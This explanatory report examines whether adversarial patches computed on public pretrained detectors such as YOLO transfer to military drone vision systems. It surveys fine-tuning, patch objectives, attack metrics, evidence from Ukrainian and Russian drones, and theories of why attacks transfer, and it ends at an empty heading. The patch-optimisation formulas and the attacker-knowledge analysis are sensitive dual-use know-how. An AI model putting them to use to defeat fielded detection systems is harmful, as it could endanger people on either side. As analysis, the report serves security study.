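# Shared pretrained backbones and open-source detectors as a source of transferable attacks on military AI

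## What are pretrained backbones, open detectors and transfer attacks?

An object detector is a neural network that draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels them. Armed forces want detectors that pick out vehicles and people in drone footage, and most of what a team needs to make one is free to download, including network designs and weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts until the network performs well. A team can take a published detector and train it further on its own pictures, which costs far less than training one from scratch. An adversary can also download the same files and search them for a pattern that makes the detector fail. If the pattern also works on a military model built from those files, the adversary can attack a system it has never had access to.

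An army that wants a vehicle detector for a small reconnaissance drone could download one from the YOLO family ("You Only Look Once", a line of fast open detectors that began in 2016), with weights already trained on everyday photographs. It could then train the detector further on a couple of thousand labelled frames of tanks, trucks and howitzers. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, but used civilian images for the further training. The group included the Dutch research organisation TNO, Germany's Fraunhofer IOSB and the arms makers Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and Hensoldt. They trained six versions of YOLO and two detectors of a rival design, DETR, on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities, then ran them on 3,316 frames of people and vehicles from a non-public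 military dataset. They wanted to know whether public models and civilian pictures could replace scarce military data, and concluded that training on military images is still crucial.

### The parts of a detector

*YOLOv4* (Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao, 2020) describes a layout that current versions still follow. The first and largest part, the backbone, passes the image through many layers that compute features (numbers that record how strongly some visual pattern is present at each spot) on coarser and coarser grids. The neck, a set of connecting layers, then merges coarse features with fine ones so that the detector can find both a truck twenty pixels long and one that fills the frame. Finally, the head outputs the boxes, each with a class name and a confidence score. *YOLO26* (2026) describes a recent version whose head has separate outputs for small, medium and large objects.

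YOLO does all this in one pass. Faster R-CNN, an older open detector, works in two stages, first proposing regions that may hold an object and then classifying each one. RT-DETR, one of the DETR designs that Liezenga and colleagues tested, uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models. All three have a backbone, which a developer can often swap for another.

### What the public weights supply

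Pretraining means training a network on a large general dataset before anyone adapts it to a task. The two most widely used datasets are ImageNet and COCO. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.28 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) introduced COCO, which has 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects of 91 types that a four-year-old would recognise. The types include cars, trucks and suitcases, but not tanks. Developers used to pretrain only the backbone, on ImageNet. The YOLO weights that most people now download come from training the whole detector on COCO, so an army that uses them gets a working neck and head as well.

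Training a network on photographs of everyday objects such as suitcases can help it find a howitzer, because its early layers learn to respond to edges and blobs of colour, which every photograph contains. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) split ImageNet's classes into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on one half. They copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half. The first two layers worked almost as well on the new classes as on the old. Later layers were more specific to the original classes and transferred less well.

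Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained network on task data. In head-only fine-tuning, engineers freeze every layer before the head, so those layers keep their exact public weights. In full fine-tuning, they let every weight change. Many teams freeze only some of the layers before the head. Gandhi and Gandhi (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting*, adapted a small COCO-pretrained YOLOv8 to recognise six kinds of fruit and scored it by mean average precision (mAP), the standard measure for detectors, which runs from 0 to 1. Head-only fine-tuning gave 0.675, unfreezing from layer 15 onward gave 0.752, and unfreezing from layer 10 onward gave 0.773. Even in that last model, the first ten layers were identical to those in the public file. *Bee Detection and Tracking at Hive Entrance using YOLO11 and ByteTrack* (2026) reports a smaller gap on a stricter version of mAP, with about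 0.75 for a frozen backbone and 0.784 for full fine-tuning.

An army that wants the best accuracy therefore has a reason to retrain the public weights, but if it has very few images it may do better to change them little, because a large network can memorise a small dataset when all its weights are free to change. Retraining may also leave some effects of the original training in place. When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers train along with the rest, the new network ended up slightly more accurate than one trained only on the new classes, and they inferred that effects of the first dataset "still linger" after 450,000 further training steps. The lingering effect was a benefit, and the network was of a kind now long out of date, so the result doesn't show whether weaknesses linger too.

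Starting from random weights is possible, but it takes data. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, trained the same detector with and without ImageNet pretraining on shrinking samples of COCO:

| COCO training images | mAP with pretraining | mAP from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.260 | 0.259 |
| 3,500 | 0.160 | 0.093 |
| 1,000 | 0.099 | 0.035 |

With 10,000 images, the only advantage left was faster training. Public military datasets tend to be much smaller. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of 1,700 images to train a detector for tanks, artillery, radars and soldiers. A ministry of defence may well hold more images in secret, and one with tens of thousands of labelled frames would need public weights much less.

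Public weights still need fine-tuning for unfamiliar views. *Enhanced Vehicle Speed Detection Considering Lane Recognition Using Drone Videos in California* (2025) reports that an unmodified YOLOv11, run on traffic video filmed from directly above, often labelled vehicles as suitcases, cell phones or benches. Fine-tuning on 784 images, made by cropping, rotating and changing the exposure of 297 originals, raised its accuracy to 88%. Almost anyone can collect a few hundred images, which is much of the appeal of starting from a pretrained model.

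### Adversarial examples and patches

Training shows a network an image x with the right answer y and adjusts the weights to lower the loss L, a number that is large when the network's output is far from y. An attacker can run the same machinery the other way round: hold the weights still and adjust the image so that the loss goes up. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. Written out, for a network f and a change δ to the image, the attacker's problem is to

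maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The limit ε keeps the change small. Most people would not notice a change of up to ε = 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The attacker solves the problem in small steps. At each step, the attacker computes which direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, moves the pixel slightly in that direction, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. Computing the direction requires the model's weights.

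Nobody can adjust every pixel that a drone's camera records by a few shades. An attacker on the ground needs something to print or paint, and this is the adversarial patch. Here the limit falls on the area. Inside the patch the colours are free, and the pattern may be as garish as the attacker likes; outside it the image stays as it was. One pattern also has to work in many pictures, so the attacker looks for the patch P that will

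minimise the average of s(x with P in place) over many images x, positions, sizes and lighting conditions,

where s is the detector's highest score for the object that carries the patch. Once s falls below the detector's threshold, the box disappears. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used an objective of this kind against a YOLOv3 that they had fine-tuned from COCO weights on overhead pictures of cars, which makes it a near civilian relative of the army's detector. They added one penalty for colours that printers cannot reproduce and another for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Their patch for a car roof was a sheet about 1.2 metres by 0.84.

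Woo and Lee had the weights of the detector they were attacking. The army's adversary lacks the target's weights, so it must compute the patch on another model, called the surrogate, and hope that the patch also works on the target. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. Researchers have several explanations for why attacks transfer, including that different networks trained on similar pictures come to rely on similar cues.

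### Measuring an attack

Attack success rate is the share of inputs that the target model handled correctly before the attack and gets wrong after it. Suppose 100 frames each show one tank, and a drone's detector finds 80 of them. With patches on the tanks, it misses 60 of those 80. The attack success rate is 60/80, or 75%.

Not all papers count this way. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) divides all wrong answers under attack by all test images. In the example, this gives a success rate of 80% if the 20 tanks missed at the start stay missed. This method overstates the attack's effect when the detector is already inaccurate. If a detector finds 50 of the 100 tanks and loses none of them to the patch, the attack's success rate is still 50%.

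To compute mean average precision (mAP), a predicted box is usually counted as right if the area where it overlaps the true box, divided by the total area the two cover together, is at least 0.5. The boxes are then ranked by confidence. Suppose the test images contain four vehicles and the detector outputs five boxes which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Precision, the share of boxes so far that are right, is 1, 1 and 3/4 at the three right boxes, and the missed vehicle counts as 0. The average precision is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 0.69, though benchmarks smooth the calculation slightly. The mAP is the mean of this figure over all classes. The stricter version that He and colleagues used also averages over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

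Suppose patches suppress the first and fourth boxes. The remaining boxes are right, wrong and wrong, in that order, and the average precision falls by 0.44 to 1/4. In *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection*, Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) measure patches by this kind of drop. Any piece of cardboard would cause some of the drop by hiding part of the object, so they also tested plain grey squares and random noise.

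A drop in mAP has to be judged against the starting level, which can be low for military targets. Liezenga and colleagues' best mAP on their military frames was 0.293 at the 0.5 overlap threshold. Part of the shortfall was an artefact of how the boxes were drawn. Some predicted boxes left out a tank's gun barrel, which the true box included, and this reduced the overlap even though the detector had found the tank.

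### What the attacker has, and what the models share

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the target, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the target, but may be able to query it by sending inputs and seeing its outputs. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two, and Arakelyan and colleagues use the term for an attacker who knows at least the public backbone the target was built from.

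The army's adversary can download any number of public models. It may know or guess which one the army used, which would make it a grey-box attacker, or it may have no idea. It lacks the battlefield images and the final weights, and it cannot query the drone's detector. This rules out attacks that find a working pattern by trial and error, typically in fewer than 1,000 queries according to NIST. The adversary also cannot test a patch on the detector before relying on it to protect a vehicle. If it captured a drone and extracted the weights, it would become a white-box attacker and would not need a transfer attack.

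"The same model" is a loose phrase for what links a public copy to a fielded one. Two models can have the same architecture, the same starting weights or the same training data, and these come apart:

| Pair of models | Architecture | Starting weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public YOLOv8, and the army's version fine-tuned from it | Same, apart from the list of classes | Same | COCO in common; battlefield images only in the army's |
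| Public YOLOv8, and a YOLOv8 that the army trains from random weights on its own images | Same | Different | Different |
| Public YOLOv8 and public RT-DETR | Different | Different | COCO in common |

Two models that share one of the three do not necessarily share the others. Starting weights are a partial exception. A weight file fits only the layers it came from, so two models with the same starting weights must have the same design in the layers they copied. Their fine-tuning data can still be entirely different.

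Experiments often blur these distinctions. All 28 detectors that Bayer and colleagues tested use official COCO weights, so they were all trained on the same photographs. A patch that transfers between them may work because of the shared training data, so its success is weak evidence that it would work against a detector whose owner fine-tuned it on tanks.

### The chain of claims

For the army's drone to be at risk in the way described, five things have to be true.

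1. Militaries build fielded vision models from public backbones or detectors.
2. The weaknesses of the public network pass through fine-tuning into the military one.
3. An attack computed on the public copy carries over to the fielded model, with no queries to guide it.
4. The pattern still works once somebody has printed or painted it and a real camera photographs it from a distance, in whatever weather there is.
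5. The defenders have not removed the weakness, and have no other means of catching the attack.

The argument depends on all five claims, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. If each claim independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. The real claims are matters of degree, and they aren't independent. For instance, a patch strong enough to transfer easily may also work better in rain and at a distance.

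The second claim is also less essential than it seems, because attacks sometimes transfer between networks that share no weights. Even if fine-tuning removed every inherited weakness, a patch computed on a public model might still hide a tank from the drone, and the army would gain little by training its detector from scratch.

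## How much military vision is built from public parts?

Armed forces seldom publish the designs of the vision software they field. Outsiders infer them from developers' accounts, wreckage, research papers and guesses based on cost. The best evidence is software that someone has recovered and read or its maker has described. A computer found in wreckage shows that the weapon could run a neural network, but not which one it ran. A research paper shows what engineers tried, which may differ from what their army uses. Low cost and fast development make it more likely that a team borrowed from public sources, but they don't prove it.

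Even a source that names a network usually omits details. For example, "YOLOv5" may mean only the architecture, or also the weights that its maker, Ultralytics, offers with it.

### Ukrainian developers

The most detailed description of a Ukrainian detector comes from Oleksandr Shynkarenko, a 19-year-old with almost no experience of machine learning, in Root-Nation's *How 19-Year-Old Ukrainian Is Developing Computer Vision System for FPV Drones*. (FPV, or first-person-view, drones are small craft that a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera.) He combined his own footage with footage from open sources and spent two weeks drawing boxes around people, vehicles and drones. He then gave himself 48 hours to train two detectors on a free Google computer. For the first version of his system, Voron ("Raven"), he trained a YOLOv8s, one of the smaller models in an Ultralytics series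 from 2023, for 40 minutes on 2,100 images. For the second, he trained the larger YOLOv8m for seven hours on 13,890 images, and it reached a mean average precision of 0.794 at the 0.5 overlap threshold.

Shynkarenko had run Voron only on recorded video, and Root-Nation takes no responsibility for the accuracy of his account. The project is therefore poor evidence of what the Ukrainian army uses on its drones, but it suggests that one person with no budget can turn a public detector into a prototype military detector in under three weeks.

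Root-Nation names Voron's architecture but not its starting weights. The usual instructions for Ultralytics' software begin by loading weights trained on COCO. Judging by the results of He and colleagues, starting from those weights would have helped Shynkarenko a good deal with 2,100 images and much less with 13,890. Shynkarenko plans to keep the trained model closed and share it only under non-disclosure agreements. That would protect his final weights, but anyone can already download the architecture.

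Companies with products at the front describe a similar approach in less detail. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It found that Ukrainian firms prefer small models trained on small datasets, because these run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly as conditions change. The engineers also build on open-source software and existing vision models, especially for expendable drones, where low cost matters more than a custom design. This finding covers the industry in general and does not identify any particular backbone.

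ZIR System, one of the companies CSIS describes, sells a camera and computer about the size of a bar of soap that can be added to almost any strike drone. The software finds infantry, cars, trucks, artillery and tanks, and locks on to them from a kilometre away. According to CSIS, the network is pretrained and the company trained it on open-source data. The network may use a public backbone, but "pretrained" in a product description may only mean that the module arrives ready to use, and "open-source data" may mean videos from social media.

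Many drones described as using AI do not need an object detector. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, makes a module costing $50 to $100 that dozens of drone manufacturers install. The pilot recognises a truck on the video feed and flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the truck and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline. The company was still testing software to find targets without the pilot when CSIS spoke to it. A patch computed to make YOLO miss a truck has no obvious effect on software that follows whatever the pilot selected, though it might disrupt the network that draws the outline.

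Modules like this one also let drones of different makes run the same neural network, whether or not it began as a public one. These modules are becoming common. In 2024 Ukraine started to buy 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it contracted that year. By August 2026, according to China Aviation News's *Open-Source Software plus Commercial Hardware* (2026), modules from The Fourth Law and another Ukrainian firm, NORDA, had reached dozens of front-line units and flown on tens of thousands of missions.

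China Aviation News, an industry newspaper, makes the broadest claim about public parts. It asserts that current AI drones on both sides recognise targets mainly with light, open-source detectors of the YOLO type. The claim is plausible, but the wreckage it describes consists of computers and flight controllers, and neither shows which detector a drone used. Its evidence about flight software is better. Reporters who looked closely at Ukraine's FP-5 Flamingo, a cruise missile with a warhead of more than a tonne, found that it uses ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot popular with hobbyists. An autopilot is not a vision model, but Ukraine is evidently willing to put public code in a large and expensive weapon.

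A module's low price is weaker evidence of public parts than it seems. Software costs nothing to copy, so a company with enough customers could sell a module for $50 and still pay for a network of its own design. The size of the development team and the time it has are better evidence. A small firm that must respond to new decoys within weeks has little time to design a backbone, and existing detectors already fit the hardware. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* points out that narrow, predictable tasks such as image recognition and target locking are easier to put on drones because they need little processing power or memory. Small YOLO models suit such tasks.

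### Russian drones and the code in Zaporizhzhia

Ukrainian specialists have found the Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American chip company Nvidia, in several Russian weapons. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) lists the Molniya and V2U drones, a version of the Shahed-136 and the S-71M air-launched missile. The Jetson costs a few hundred dollars and runs neural networks well, but its presence does not show which network was on it, because the same board could run YOLO, RT-DETR or a design nobody outside Russia has seen. Quantum Systems, a German drone maker, puts the same computer in the Vector reconnaissance drones it supplies to Ukraine.

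The board may also be used for navigation. In the V2U, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), the Jetson compares the camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain, which lets the drone navigate when jamming blocks GPS. That use alone would justify the cost of the computer. In *War&Sanctions* (2026), Defence Intelligence of Ukraine therefore says only that the module in the S-71M "may indicate" the use of AI. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones with Nvidia AI and Western Tech* likewise reports only a belief that the board in the Shahed enables target recognition.

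The V2U is a small strike drone that carries a warhead of up to three kilograms. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026) states that it "reportedly" runs a trained YOLOv5. Specimens that Ukraine intercepted in late 2025 had no modem or other link to an operator, so they had to find targets by themselves. Ukrainian experts have analysed software recovered from V2Us, so somebody could have identified the network directly.

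The claim still needs some caution, because CSIS also says the network recognises things by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", while YOLOv5 assigns a class to every object it boxes. Either the description is imprecise or the drone uses the detector in an unusual way. Even if CSIS is right about the architecture, it does not say whether the Russians started from the public COCO weights.

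Investigators had a better chance of identifying a network after an attack on Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, flew towards a petrol station in the city, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded, killing three people. According to Meduza's summary of the *New York Times* investigation (2026), it was one of about six drones that flew together without transmitting radio signals, and none had an antenna for contact with an operator. Ukrainian officials believe the operators sent it to the petrol station and its software chose the final target, probably the propane tanks.

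The drone's Jetson was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could open the terrain images it used for navigation and read code that showed which kinds of objects the drone had been trained to attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that modules from intact test drones were also unencrypted, so the experts had several copies to examine. DroneXL argues that readable code is much stronger evidence than a chip because it shows what the chip was doing.

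Published accounts of the code have not established which network the drone used; Meduza, Militarnyi and DroneXL do not name one. The drone cannot have been running an unmodified public COCO detector, because its target list includes propane tanks and petrol pumps, and COCO has no class for either. Somebody must have trained the detector on other images. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told the *New York Times* that the training took place in simulation, which would spare the Russians from collecting and labelling thousands of photographs of petrol stations. His account does not establish whether they began with public weights.

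Ukrainian specialists may already know whether the module's network was built on a public backbone. The module would need to hold the network's weights to run it, and anyone with those files could compare them with public ones. Layers that the Russians had frozen during training would match the public file, apart from rounding or other changes made to fit the network on the board. Full fine-tuning would change every layer, but the weights would usually remain much closer to the public ones than to those of an unrelated network. Publishing the comparison would give the firmest evidence yet on whether fielded drones contain public backbones, but it would also reveal to the Russians what their opponents had learned.

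These test drones differ from the ordinary Molniya. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the more expensive Lancets. CSIS reports that every mass-produced Molniya has basic machine vision, but this vision works much like The Fourth Law's module. An operator marks the target, and the drone then follows a moving, high-contrast object without classifying it. Counting every drone with "AI" would therefore greatly exaggerate the number that contain an object detector.

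### The United States, Europe and China

The American evidence is older and concerns tools more than finished systems. In 2018 Google confirmed that it was supplying its open-source TensorFlow software to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to find objects in drone video. TensorFlow is a toolkit for building and training neural networks. Engineers can use it to fine-tune a published detector or to train one of their own design, so the disclosure did not reveal which backbone Maven used or whether its weights were public.

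The same year, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US military, released xView, a public dataset of about a million labelled objects in satellite pictures. Its 60 classes include trucks, aircraft and ships. The two organisations also provided baseline models for a public competition, built on SSD, an open detector that works in one pass like YOLO. Competitors were supposed to beat the baseline, so it is weak evidence of what the agency used for its own work. The release does show that Pentagon engineers were comfortable with open detectors, and it gave outsiders a dataset much closer to military imagery than COCO.

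The European evidence is more recent. The arms makers in the study by Liezenga and colleagues regarded public detectors as a serious option, but the need for military training images suggests that a fielded system's final weights would differ considerably from those in the public file. The study does not establish that any of the companies sells a weapon that contains one of these detectors.

China's armed forces have not recently fought an enemy that could collect and take apart their drones, so there is no evidence from captured drones comparable to that from Ukraine. Researchers at Chinese military universities publish detectors built on YOLO, and their papers show that they know the public tools well. But academic researchers everywhere commonly build detectors on YOLO, partly because it lets them compare their results with others'. Weapons designers don't share these academic reasons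 for using it.

### Private footage and proprietary software

There is some evidence against heavy reliance on public parts. Ukraine's defence ministry has built a large private collection of labelled drone footage, which CSIS describes as a "universal military data set". The Avengers team behind it lets approved companies train models on selected parts inside a protected system, without handing over the images. A manufacturer can ask for footage that matches its drone's camera and altitude. The team also keeps separate test images that include camouflaged tanks and tanks under anti-drone nets. A model trained this way could be very good at recognising things that are absent from every public dataset.

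Russia has a similar system, Mushtra-E, from the drone maker Kronshtadt, for retraining the networks on military drones. It accepts only trusted data from the user's own aircraft and automates the cycle of checking new pictures, retraining the network and sending it back to the drones. According to CSIS, Kronshtadt developed it with a state research institute that maintains its own training database. Frequent retraining would make a fielded model harder to copy because the model would keep changing.

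Fine-tuning normally combines public weights with private footage, so an army with thousands of hours of combat video may still start from public YOLO weights to save training time. A large video collection makes those weights less necessary, but we cannot infer from a ministry's collection whether its developers used them.

"Proprietary" is similarly ambiguous. ZALA, which makes the Lancet, uses software called IRRA in its civilian drones, and CSIS infers from an operator's interview that the military versions run the same software. ZALA has not disclosed which neural network it uses. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia copied the hardware of the Hornet, an attack drone from the American company Swift Beat, but not the proprietary software that makes it effective. That software's value could lie in its training data or flight control, either of which could be combined with a public backbone,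 or the software could equally be original throughout.

Skydio, an American drone maker, is a stronger counterexample. It began developing object tracking for consumer drones in 2014 and later adapted the software for military use. CSIS reports that its own deep learning and computer vision teams keep refining its detection models for both ordinary and infrared cameras. A firm with such teams and more than ten years of its own data has much less reason to download a detector than Shynkarenko did. Its engineers may still have borrowed a published architecture, as developers commonly do, but an adversary would have no good reason to assume so.

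Many Ukrainian companies encrypt their drones' software to prevent Russia from copying it. Encryption makes it harder for an enemy to learn the model from wreckage, but it also keeps independent researchers from finding out how common public parts are. The known systems therefore come disproportionately from amateurs who talk freely and makers who left their code readable. Both groups may rely on public tools more than the makers of better-protected systems do.

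### Cheap drones and classified systems

What outsiders know varies with the component. For the systems on which there is some public information, the starting weights are the largest gap:

| System | Architecture | Starting weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voron prototypes | YOLOv8s and YOLOv8m | Not stated; COCO weights likely for the first | Own footage and open sources |
| ZIR module | Not stated | Not stated | Open-source data |
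| V2U | Reportedly YOLOv5 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Molniya in the Zaporizhzhia tests | Not published | Not published | Reportedly simulated scenes |
| Skydio X10D | Not stated | Not stated | Large internal collection; details not public |

None of these systems is a fielded weapon confirmed to contain public weights. For cheap drones, the evidence is indirect but consistent. Small teams work quickly with limited data, and public detectors suit the small computers they use. CSIS's interviews describe engineers working this way, and its report on the V2U names a public detector in a weapon that has seen combat. If a cheap drone recognises targets by itself, the best single guess is that its detector belongs to the YOLO family. The detector was probably also trained from public starting weights, particularly if the developer had only a few thousand images. An adversary would still have to guess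 the version and size, and how much that matters depends on how well attacks transfer between models.

This reasoning does not carry over to classified systems. A large air force or intelligence agency can afford to develop its own architecture and may have millions of labelled images. Some of its sensors, such as radar, produce images so unlike everyday photographs that COCO weights help less. But its contractors hire engineers who learned on public models, and a large budget is no reason to redo work that anyone can download. Public evidence cannot show which of these factors matter more in a given programme, so any percentage for the share of military vision built from public parts would be a guess.

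## Why would an attack made on one model fool another?

A pattern computed to break one network often works on another, even when the two were trained separately and have different weights. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, put the success rate in earlier studies at around 30 to 70%. An early explanation, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) traces to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, is that networks respond almost linearly to small changes and that different networks learn similar functions. If so, the direction in which an attack moves the image matters most, and a direction that harms one model will tend to harm others.

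### A linear example

Imagine two very simple detectors. The surrogate gives an image x a "tank" score of w·x, which means that it multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. The target does the same with its own weights v, and reports a tank if v·x is above a threshold. The attacker knows w but not v. For a change of fixed length ε (here the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, not the limit on each pixel), the surrogate's score falls most if the change points directly against w. That change lowers the target's score by

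ε‖v‖cosθ,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and θ is the angle between w and v. Suppose that the target's score for a photograph of a tank is 2 above the threshold, and that ‖v‖ = 1. The change needed to hide the tank then depends only on the angle:

| cosθ | Length of change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (same direction) | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 |
| 0 (right angles) | No length is enough |

A cosine of 0.3 is far better than chance. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, positive or negative. With a cosine that small, the attacker would need a change of nearly 800. Transfer therefore requires some reason for the two models to be alike, though they need not be very alike.

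*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives the same formula for more complicated models by replacing weights with gradients. A model's gradient at an image is the direction in which a small change to the image raises the model's loss fastest. Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. To a first approximation, it equals the fraction of a white-box attack's effect that a transferred attack keeps.

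This approximation is reliable only for small changes to the image, or for networks whose response is fairly smooth. A linear model has the same w for every image, but a deep network's gradient differs between images and changes direction as the attacker alters the image. An attack may start out well aligned and lose that alignment after a few steps, or the target's score may fall quickly and then level off above the threshold. The attacker also cannot calculate the alignment in advance, because that requires the target's gradient.

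Demontis and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android malware, using surrogates and targets trained on separate examples. Attacks transferred better between better-aligned pairs. The size of the target's gradient also mattered, as the formula predicts. A target with ‖v‖ = 2 would need half the change in each row of the table, whichever surrogate the attacker used. They also found that simpler surrogates, whose training penalised large weights, usually produced attacks that transferred better, even when trained on a fifth of the data. A complex model's loss has many small bumps, and an attack can end up on a bump that no other model has.

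These were small models on easy tasks, but there is some newer support. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied the strength of the bias toward simple functions in versions of CLIP, an open image model. The surrogates with the strongest bias gave the most effective attacks, although one intermediate setting did not fit the pattern.

### Shared cues in the training data

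Gradient alignment describes when attacks transfer, but it doesn't explain why separately trained models are aligned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the reason lies in the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the right label but that people don't notice. Training rewards a network for using anything predictive, so different networks rely on the same faint patterns, and an attack that reverses one of these patterns misleads every network that uses it.

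They made this precise for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns an image x into a number. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is a non-robust feature if it is useful but

the average of min y·f(x + δ) over the allowed changes δ is below zero.

In other words, the feature normally points to the right answer, but an attacker making small changes can turn it against the model.

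Their best-known experiment used CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it, then relabelled the image with the network's wrong answer. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. If the alterations had been noise peculiar to the first network, the new one should have scored no better than the 10% expected from guessing. It scored 63.3% when the wrong labels were random. In a harder version, each class always received the same wrong label, so the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong class, and the new network still scored 43.7%. Since both scores were well above 10%, the alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

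To connect this with transfer, the group trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50, a widely used open backbone. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks computed on the ResNet-50. The theory predicts this pattern, though five architectures is a small sample.

Shared non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example, since some evidently exploit quirks of a single model. Ilyas and colleagues themselves point to work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions the sharp division between robust and non-robust features, arguing that both rest on the same underlying patterns.

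A large recent evaluation also suggests that robust features can carry an attack. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, built ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures. Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them, which should make it rely less on non-robust features. If only those features carried attacks across, adversarially trained surrogates should be poor ones. In a test on a subset of these models, they were better:

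| Surrogate | Accuracy left to ordinary targets | Accuracy left to adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Lower accuracy means a more successful attack. The bottom-right figure is the most informative because both models in each pair had learned to resist small changes, yet shared weaknesses to larger ones (up to 16 brightness levels per pixel, twice the barely visible 8). *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. Among 68 defended CIFAR-10 models, the more robust ones were not consistently better surrogates. But Awad and colleagues compared defended models with undefended ones, while the 68 models all had some defence. Both results can be true if some robustness helps a surrogate and further robustness adds little.

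If attacks transfer because models rely on the same cues, an attack's success against the army's detector depends partly on the images that detector was trained on. A patch computed on a public YOLO model exploits cues that were useful on the COCO dataset, so it should work better on a detector fine-tuned on ordinary colour video of vehicles than on one trained on thermal images, which lack many of those cues.

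### How a network stores its features

The newest theory looks inside the network. A backbone such as ResNet-18 summarises an image in 512 numbers, yet it may have to tell 1,000 classes apart. It cannot give every class a direction at right angles to all the others, so the directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. The reading for feature j is then

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over every other feature i,

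where aⱼ is how strongly feature j is really present and vⱼ is its direction. The sum is interference. In ordinary pictures few features are active at once and it stays small, but an attacker can activate a combination that no natural picture contains.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested how attacks transfer between toy networks that represented seven classes in only two dimensions. When the inputs were unrelated, networks with different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% of attacks transferred. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful adversarial example.

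Superposition adds a step to the argument of Ilyas and colleagues. Networks trained on similar data pack their features in similar ways, and the packing determines which changes to an input will fool them. The same feature might be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which features it overlaps with. Stevinson and colleagues found signs of this interference in image classifiers, with similar patterns across random starts, but their transfer rates come from toy networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reaches a similarly limited conclusion from toy models and a ResNet-18, calling superposition "at least one causal factor".

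### Overlapping directions and overshooting

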